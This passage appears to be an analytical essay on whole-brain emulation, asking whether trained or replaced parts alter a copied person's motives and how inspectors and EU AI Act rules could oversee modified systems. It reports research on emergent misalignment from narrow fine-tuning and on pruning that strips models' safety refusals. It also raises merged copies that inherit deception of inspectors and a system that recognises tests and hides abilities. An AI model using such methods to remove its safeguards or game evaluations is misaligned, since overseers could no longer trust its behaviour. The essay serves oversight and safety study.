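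Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can change moral judgement while sparing much else. The 2018 review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with this damage judge most moral dilemmas normally, except when they would have to seriously harm someone themselves, usually to save several others. In those cases they accept the harm more often than healthy people do, decide faster and show weaker bodily signs of emotion. They also pay less attention to intentions, so they tend to judge a failed attempt to hurt someone by its harmless outcome.

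The evidence comes from small groups. One influential study had only six patients, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, describes a dispute over what its result means. According to one theory of moral judgement, part of the damaged tissue helps produce the choices these patients made more often. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, includes a study of 13 people with a form of dementia that affects behaviour and 19 healthy people. The patients accepted harm more often, even in relatively easy cases, and this tendency was linked to lost tissue in the same region. Dementia also damages other regions, and both kinds of study measure answers to stories, which may differ from what people would do.

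The worry is that a replacement part could change the engineer's motives yet pass nearly every test. She could still explain why bridges must be safe and recognise an unsafe design. The change might appear only when she had to decide whether to endanger a few workers to finish a project that would help thousands.

### Drives and what people learn from them

Byrnes's theory of the brain could explain why location might matter so much. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and has almost no useful knowledge at birth. The Steering Subsystem has innate circuits for hunger, pain, affection and other drives. Its signals train the rest of the brain, so a child who feels good when a parent smiles learns to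 want whatever produces smiles.

On this theory, the effects of a faulty replacement in the Steering Subsystem might take a long time to appear. The Learning Subsystem stores the engineer's existing habits and opinions, so she could behave normally at first and then acquire new aims as she learned.

Not everything in the Learning Subsystem is safe to replace. Many of an adult's motives are learned, such as loyalty to a profession or disgust at fraud, and that learning must be stored somewhere. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is part of the Learning Subsystem, alters moral judgement. If the engineer lost that tissue, she might relearn similar values through her intact drives, but only if she had similar experiences, and a life spent designing bridges in a data centre would be very different from her childhood.

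The patient evidence therefore supports Byrnes's view that location matters more than size, but it does not support a simple division in which the old, deep structures hold the motives and everything else is skill. The dopamine drugs complicate that division further because they alter learning in several places at once. Operators would need to ask whether a part creates drives, stores values learned from them, or controls how quickly a choice becomes an action. A small replacement in any of these roles could change the engineer's conduct.

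### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models allow better-controlled experiments, because researchers can change one thing in a model and compare it with the original. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a coding assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

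The hostility depended on the code's apparent purpose. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. So the coding skill itself did not cause the hostility. Training without that stated purpose seems to have strengthened something more general, closer to a willingness to harm the user.

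Follow-up work has made the effect easier to produce and study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by retraining models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Up to 40% of the retrained models' answers were misaligned. In one experiment, a tiny added component that pushed the model's internal activity in a single direction was enough to cause the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent different kinds of characters. Strengthening a pattern associated with toxic characters made a model misbehave. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect of the bad training.

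How far this applies to the engineer depends on why it happens. A language model has learned to imitate millions of writers, including cruel and dishonest ones, so a little training may simply make one sort of character more likely than another. A human brain has a much more settled character, so training her to cut a corner on one bridge might not make her worse in other ways. But a module built from a pretrained language model would still contain the characters it had learned to imitate. If that module phrased her thoughts or ranked her goals, operators who retrained it for one narrow task could change her behavior well beyond that task.

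### Pruning and merging networks

Pruning an artificial network means removing connections that contribute little to its performance. One common method estimates the importance of a connection of strength w as

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the network's error on a chosen set of examples. This approximates how much the error would change if the connection disappeared. The choice of examples is crucial. If every example is a bridge design, a connection that affects only the engineer's honesty will score close to zero, and the operators will delete it.

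Wei and colleagues reported a similar result in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They looked for connections in language models that mattered for refusing dangerous requests but not for general ability. Removing these connections, about 3% of the total, largely destroyed the models' tendency to refuse but had little effect on their other abilities.

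Pruning can make a model safer. In *Pruning for Protection* (2024), Hasan and colleagues removed up to 20% of the connections in several language models by a method that did not target safety, and the models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues compared pruning with quantisation, which keeps every connection but stores its strength less precisely. They found that moderate quantisation preserved trustworthiness better.

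Refusing a request is much narrower than having a good motive, and developers usually add it late in training, which may be why so few connections control it. A person's concern for others develops over a lifetime and may be spread more widely through the brain.

Developers can also merge models that started as copies of the same network and were then trained differently. The simplest method is to average the strengths of corresponding connections. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular methods pass on a model's bad behaviour along with its expertise, so one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. Using safety examples to help choose how much of each model to include reduced the problem.

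This method needs connections that match one to one, which two different people's brains do not have. Copies of the engineer would have them, at least until the copies had grown or lost many synapses. An employer might therefore try to average a copy specialised in tunnels with one specialised in bridges. If either had also learned to deceive inspectors, the result could inherit that along with the engineering knowledge. No one knows whether averaging would produce a working brain, since real neurons, unlike these networks, depend on precise timing.

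### Parts that fit but carry different information

Splicing parts from different brains has a closer counterpart in model stitching, in which researchers join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another by training a small connecting layer between them. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined image-recognition networks that had learned in quite different ways, with little loss of accuracy. This seemed to support Gwern's argument that separately trained networks are often much the same.

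Smith, Mannering and Marcu challenge that conclusion in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025). They successfully stitched together networks that relied on different features of an image. They also stitched parts trained on different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image-recognition networks. The connecting layer only had to turn one set of groups into another that the later layers could use, whether or not the two sides represented the same thing.

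The engineer's operators could make the same mistake. Suppose they replaced the region that tells her whether a colleague is upset, and trained the connections until her conversations went well. The original region responded to signs of distress, but the new module might respond only to a raised voice. She would still behave properly with a colleague who shouted, but she would fail to notice that a colleague who had gone quiet was upset. A replacement that works well with the rest of her brain is therefore only weak evidence that what she cared about has been preserved.

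### An experiment on an emulated animal

Patients give evidence about real motives, but doctors cannot run the same patient twice, once with an implant and once without. Researchers can do that with an artificial network, but it has no hypothalamus and may have no motives in the relevant sense. A faithful emulation of an animal would give evidence about real motives and could also be run both ways. A mouse would be more informative than a fly, because it cares for its young and its deep brain structures are much more like a person's.

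Researchers could start many copies of the emulated mouse from the same saved state. In one group, they would replace a small part of the hypothalamus with a trained module. In a second group, they would replace a much larger part of the visual cortex with a module that reproduced the original signals as accurately as the first module did. In a third group, they would remove the original part and reconnect it, to show whether the reconnection itself did harm.

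The tests should measure what each mouse wants when it has to give something up. Researchers could vary how much food a mouse must leave behind to reach its young, or how much danger it must face for a drink of water. Suppose two unaltered copies disagree on a fraction D<sub>0</sub> of choices because of ordinary variation. If an altered copy disagrees with an unaltered one on a fraction D<sub>1</sub>, the effect of the replacement is roughly D<sub>1</sub> − D<sub>0</sub>.

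Byrnes's theory predicts that the small hypothalamic module will change the animals' choices more than the large visual one, provided the mice can still see well enough to do the tests. It also predicts that the effect will grow as the mice learn, so the researchers would have to repeat the tests after the mice had lived in new surroundings for weeks. If both replacements changed the choices by similar amounts, motives would seem to depend more on the rest of the brain than Byrnes believes. Neither result would settle whether a person's honesty could survive the same treatment, since mice have nothing obviously comparable to honesty.

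Today's fly and mouse models are not faithful enough for this experiment. Researchers could run a rougher version in living rats by disabling the connection from CA3 to CA1, replacing it with the chip for months, and measuring how hard each rat would work for food, safety or company. The rat studies so far have measured only whether the animal remembered the lever.

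## How a mixed system could be checked and regulated

People would trust an emulation because it copies someone whose character they already know. To decide whether an altered emulation still deserved that trust, an inspector would want to know how much of the copy remained and whether the copied parts still determined the system's goals. Both would be hard to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria, even for models of worms and flies, among the field's main problems.

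An inspector could check where the system's parts came from, whether it behaves like the original person, whether it reacts to disturbances as that person's brain would, and what happens to its goals when someone switches off a part. Each of these tests can pass a system that should fail.

### Counting the copied parts

The origin test measures what share of a system came from a brain. If m parameters have values that somebody measured in the person's brain, and t have values that came from training or design, the score is

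m / (m + t).

To check an operator's figure, an inspector would pick parameters at random and ask for the scan or the training run behind each one. If 300 randomly chosen parameters all trace back to the scan, the inspector can be about 95% confident that at least 99% of all the parameters do. But the hypothalamus takes up less than 1% of the brain, so the operator could have replaced all of it with trained parameters and still passed this check. To catch that, the inspector would have to sample every region separately and know which regions matter most.

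The score also depends on how people count. The network that learned to add whole numbers using a fly's wiring has 25.6 million copied connections, each with a strength learned from scratch. If the existence of a connection counts as one measured fact and its strength as one trained number, the network scores 50%. If only the strengths count, it scores zero. Values that a program infers from a scan, such as a synapse's strength from its size, fall between measured and trained. Operators would want to count these as measured whenever they could.

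### Comparing behaviour

A behavioural match is the share of decisions on which the system agrees with the original person over a stated period, compared with how consistent that person's own decisions are. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on how long they can learn (seconds, days or years) and on whether they behave correctly only in familiar situations or also in new ones.

In the year before the civil engineer's scan, researchers would record her decisions and ask her some of the same questions twice, weeks apart. They would withhold part of this record from the people building the emulation, and an inspector would later present the system with the same situations. If the engineer repeats her own decision 95% of the time, a test of 1,000 decisions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a system that agreed with her only 92% of the time would almost certainly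 differ from her.

The decisions that matter most are rare. If one decision in 10,000 seriously tests her honesty, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. The inspector could invent harder cases, but the engineer never faced them, so nobody knows what she would have done. A distilled emulation could also pass this test, because its developers would have trained it to produce the behaviour that the inspector measures.

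### The same activity from different mechanisms

Comparing neural activity as well as behaviour would make the test much stricter, but two systems can have the same activity and still work differently.

Suppose that one neuron in the engineer's brain fires at a rate x<sub>1</sub> when a design could hurt someone, and a second fires at a rate x<sub>2</sub> when other people would find out. A third neuron combines them into a reluctance to approve the design:

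y = a x<sub>1</sub> + b x<sub>2</sub>.

In her ordinary work, people always find out about a dangerous design, so x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are always equal and only the sum a + b affects y. No recording of that work, however long, could distinguish an emulation with a = 1 and b = 0 from one with a = 0 and b = 1, because their activity would be the same. If she could hurt someone in secret, the first would be just as reluctant as before, but the second would not be reluctant. The same problem arises whenever two signals rise and fall together, though real neurons rarely have such clear meanings.

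Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how large this problem can be in a very small circuit. They modelled the nerve cells that produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern in the lobster's stomach. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to the strongest that could make a difference, and used five or six versions of each neuron. This produced

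5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000

circuits. They simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order, and 452,516 of them (2.2% of the total) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of each cycle. In these successful circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, but the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Even when Prinz and colleagues looked only for circuits within 10% of a chosen one on every measure, they found hundreds, and most synapses still varied over their full range. In a more recent study of models of the same circuit, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the models had similar rhythms, but seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values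 allowed.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether real nervous systems have such varied settings, and whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Even if real lobsters vary much less, an inspector who compared the rhythm of one of these models with a lobster's could not tell whether the model's settings were right. More varied tests might help, since Prinz and colleagues suggest that many of their model circuits might fail if they also had to work properly under the chemicals that change the rhythm in a living animal.

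Larger networks trained on more demanding tasks have the same problem. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, those with similar performance could have very different internal solutions. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. A harder test might therefore make a trained module's activity look more like the original's without making its wiring more similar.

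The evidence is weaker still when researchers can record only some of the neurons. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated a network that remembered a running total by passing activity along a chain, then fitted a model to recordings of part of it. The fitted model instead appeared to remember the total by staying in one of a row of stable states. It scored 6.13 on a measure that other researchers use to detect this kind of memory, compared with 6.67 for a model fitted to a network that did work that way. The mistake could affect judgments about motives, because researchers have used similar fitted models to argue that animals build up drives such as aggression through this kind of memory.

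A wiring diagram helps considerably in predicting the activity of neurons that haven't been recorded. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one network, the teacher, to stand for a brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons, and trained it to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student could then predict the activity of the other neurons well above chance, which it could not do without the wiring. The number of neurons they had to record depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from the circuits that control a fly larva's movements and the other from those for an adult fly's sense of direction. The theory can also be used to identify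 which neurons are most worth recording.

This result is encouraging for human emulation, because a scan provides the wiring but recordings are scarce. If the activity of a human brain contains fairly few independent patterns, recording a modest number of neurons might be enough. But nobody knows how many patterns a person's whole range of behaviour involves, and predictions well above chance may still be too poor to show that a conscience is intact. Because the result concerns activity, it also does not reveal how the connections change as a person learns. It is of little use for a trained hippocampus, which has no measured wiring.

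### Disturbing the same part in brain and model

To test causal match, researchers disturb the same component in the brain and in the model and compare the effects. The match is good if the difference between the two effects is usually no larger than the difference between two trials of the same disturbance on the same brain.

This test can distinguish between models that look the same during ordinary activity. If an inspector silenced the neuron that fires when other people would find out, one version of the engineer would stay just as reluctant to approve a dangerous design, and the other would lose all her reluctance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a real example of the method, where injecting current into a rhythmic circuit shifts its timing, which reveals the strengths of connections between neurons.

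To test a model of a fly's brain, researchers would modify chosen neurons in a real fly to respond to light, switch them on or off with a flash, and record how the rest of the brain responded. They would then switch the same neurons on or off in the model, whose builders must not have seen the fly's results. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field's evaluations to include disturbances of this kind, and to measure how neurons influence one another across entire small nervous systems.

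A human brain has about 3.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> pairs of neurons, too many for an inspector to test, so a fault that appeared only when two particular neurons failed together would almost certainly go unnoticed. A trained module may also have no component that corresponds to a given neuron. The inspector could then compare only the module's inputs and outputs, which raises the problem of matching activity again.

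The more basic obstacle is that scanning destroys the brain, which leaves no original to disturb. Doctors could test the engineer's responses while she was alive, for example with electrodes, but they could never return for a disturbance they had not thought of. There are three partial substitutes, and each answers a different question:

- Comparing an altered version with her stage 0 emulation shows what the later changes did. It cannot show whether the stage 0 emulation was accurate.
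- Comparing the emulation with living volunteers shows whether it responds like a human being, but not whether it responds like her.
- Testing the scanning method on animals shows how often it works. Researchers could record and disturb a mouse's brain as thoroughly as possible, scan it, and check the emulation against data that its builders had never seen.

The animal tests are the most useful of these, but they would not detect a fault that arose only in human brains or only in this one scan.

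### Switching parts off

The dependence test can be done without the original. An inspector disables a part in one of two identical copies and compares how the copies perform on a set of tasks, much as in the proposed experiment on emulated mice. Some tasks measure skills, such as calculating a load, and others measure goals, such as whether the engineer would delay a project to protect a few workers. If disabling a trained part changes only the results on the skill tasks, the part probably supplies a skill. A large change on the goal tasks suggests that training has influenced the system's goals.

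The inspector has to distinguish caring less from understanding less. An engineer who could no longer estimate risks would approve dangerous designs even if her motives had not changed. To check for this, the inspector could tell both copies exactly how dangerous each design was and see whether they still chose differently.

An important part of a system can look unimportant when it is disabled, because other parts may compensate. Prinz and colleagues expect that changes elsewhere in a circuit can often make up for an altered connection, and if two parts both support a motive, disabling either one may have no visible effect. Results from one version of a brain region also don't necessarily apply to another. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes four models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that did the same job about equally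 well. In one of them, the mossy cells, a type of neuron, never fired. Disabling these cells would make no difference to that model but could greatly affect the other three.

A short test can also miss slow effects. If the inspector switched off a trained hippocampus for an afternoon, the engineer would probably keep her goals, even if the memories the module selects would change them over several years. A longer test would be more informative, but it would mean keeping a possibly conscious person in a damaged state for months.

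### Applying the tests to three stages

The four tests give conflicting results for the engineer with external tools (stage 1), the engineer with a trained hippocampus (stage 3) and the trained system with a small copied core (stage 5). The table assumes that the engineer's original scan was accurate and that the operators trained the stage 5 system to imitate her at work.

| Test | Stage 1: external tools | Stage 3: trained hippocampus | Stage 5: small copied core |
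|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passes if the tools count separately | Passes, with well over 90% copied | Fails |
| Behavioural match | May fail, because the tools change her decisions | Passes on the first day and may fail after a year | Passes for ordinary office work |
| Causal match | Passes within the emulation | Passes outside the module, at least at first | Covers only the core |
| Dependence | Passes, because removing the tools affects only skills | Passes short tests and may fail long ones | Fails, because the trained parts determine the goals |

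An inspector who judged only by behaviour could trust the stage 5 system more than the stage 1 engineer. At stage 5, the engineer might reject a design she would once have approved, because a tool has found a flaw in it. The inspector could test her with the tools switched off, but that would be a poor test of the combination of engineer and tools that her clients use.

Stage 3 is the most worrying case because it can pass all four tests at the start. Only a long behavioural or dependence test is likely to reveal a problem, and by then the operators might be running thousands of copies.

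Averaging the results would be a mistake, because a high origin score cannot make up for a trained part that changes the system's goals. A sensible inspector would use the origin test to find the trained parts and then run a dependence test on each. Causal tests would be most useful for the copied parts, and the behavioural test would have to continue as long as the system kept learning.

### Drafting a ban on de novo AI

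A society of emulations that wanted to avoid a second transition might try to ban de novo AI. Its lawmakers would need to define the term, and the origin test offers the most precise wording: "Nobody may run a general-purpose thinking machine unless at least 90% of its parameters come from measurements of one human brain."

This rule would allow both the engineer with a trained hippocampus and a version with a trained hypothalamus, whose drives might no longer be human. An operator could evade it completely by padding a trained system with an idle copy of a brain. If the trained system had a trillion parameters and the brain had 170 trillion synapses, more than 99% of the combined system would be copied, but the trained part would do all the thinking. A company could also connect hundreds of specialised programs, none of which was general-purpose by itself.

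The same sentence would ban some systems that seem harmless. It would probably ban an emulation with a trained cerebellum, which would also fail a neuron count, and a generic human emulation that combined scans of several donors. Almost every human emulation would be illegal if inferred synapse strengths counted as trained, but counting them as measured would lead operators to describe more of their training as inference.

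Lawmakers could instead require a system to decide as the original person would. But this would make it illegal for an emulated person to change her mind, and a distilled emulation with no copied parts could still comply.

A third version comes closer to the worry: "Nobody may let a trained component determine what a thinking machine wants." It would ban the stage 5 system and let the engineer use a calculator. But it might also ban an adjustment that cured an emulated person's depression, because the cure would change what she wanted. A research tool that chose what she read could influence her goals as much as a module in her brain, and it is unclear whether the tool would count as a component. A court would have to rely on dependence tests, and expert witnesses could disagree about how long those tests should last.

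### The European rule on modified models

Regulators already face a version of this problem with ordinary AI, because one company often modifies a model built by another. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that such changes can make a model more capable or weaken its safety features, so rules that apply only to the original developer can become ineffective.

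The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The practical indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

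If the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, for example, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model that carries systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for one that does not. The new provider usually has to document only the modification, but the full safety duties apply if the original model carried systemic risk.

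The Commission chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). If the figures for the original and the modification are both off by that much, a modification that appears to use 30% of the original's computing power could have used anywhere from 16% to 56%. The measure also doesn't reflect what the computing power achieved. A small amount of retraining, far below the threshold, can make a language model hostile on unrelated subjects. Five companies could also modify a model in succession, each using 30% of the original figure, and each would remain below the threshold.

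It is uncertain whether the law would count an emulation as an AI model. If it did, the rule would work strangely. Builders measure most of a faithful emulation's parameter values instead of training them, so a third of its original training would be a very small amount, and any retuning by another company could make that company a provider. If the company could not estimate how much training the original used, it would use the fixed threshold, and the same retuning would probably fall far below it.

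By contrast, the guidelines count anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run, including distilling it or merging it with another version, as part of the same model's life. By analogy, the company that scanned the engineer could take her from stage 0 to stage 6 without creating a new model in law. The provider's duties continue throughout that life, so this is less of a loophole than it seems. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk continuously. Regulators can therefore supervise a long series of changes without deciding when the system became something different.

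The duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the one-third threshold and says that modifiers will exceed it only in exceptional circumstances. A later set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, changed other parts of the Act, including by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

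### Rules that need no sharp line

A regulator could control the engineer's operators without knowing when she stopped being an emulation, just as speed limits save lives although nothing special happens at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. The most promising approach would combine limits on capability, a record of every change, and approval in stages.

A capability threshold depends on what a system can do or control, whatever its parts are made of. The law might require a full review before any system could run a city's water supply, alter other minds or maintain its own computers without human technicians. The stage 1 engineer and the stage 5 system would need the same permission for the same job, so their operators would gain little by arguing over which was an emulation. European law already takes some account of use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from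 a regulatory think tank, explains that someone who changes a system or its area of use may become its new provider if the result is a high-risk system. Safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, so moving a system from office work to a waterworks could create new duties even if nobody had retrained it.

Keeping a system in-house would not necessarily exempt its operator from such rules. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns AI companies that the Act may cover models they never release. The Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others. Using a model to design bridges for clients would probably qualify.

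A change log would record who altered which part, when, and with what training data, and would include a copy of the system saved before the change. Inspectors could measure the total change since the last full review, so operators could not avoid scrutiny by making many small changes. The law might require a new review whenever the trained share of a system had grown by five percentage points, or whenever anyone changed a part that had affected the system's goals in a dependence test.

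With staged approval, an altered version of the engineer would first work only on designs that someone else checked. She might then move to footbridges, and to larger bridges after a year without problems. The European code of practice for the most advanced models has some of these features. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must set out in advance what will trigger an evaluation, and should update their safety plans after incidents or significant changes to a model.

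Thresholds need regular revision. The people who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warn that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have been suitable when only a handful of models exceeded it, but may soon no longer be.

Even well-designed rules would miss some dangers. A log records what operators do to a system, but not what the system learns afterwards, so it would not show a trained hippocampus slowly changing the engineer's opinions. Capability tests find only the abilities someone thought to test, and a system that recognised a test might hide an ability or answer as the original engineer would have. Reviews of individual systems also do not reveal what thousands of approved systems can do together. Each system could stay below every threshold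 while people gradually became unable to manage without them.

The rules also depend on whoever enforces them. Operators could alter copies in secret or in a country without such a law, and a government that ran the engineer for its own purposes might control both the log and the inspectors. A log that began with the stage 0 emulation also could not show anything the scan had already lost. Regulators could reduce the risk of such losses by requiring the scanning method to succeed on many animals first.
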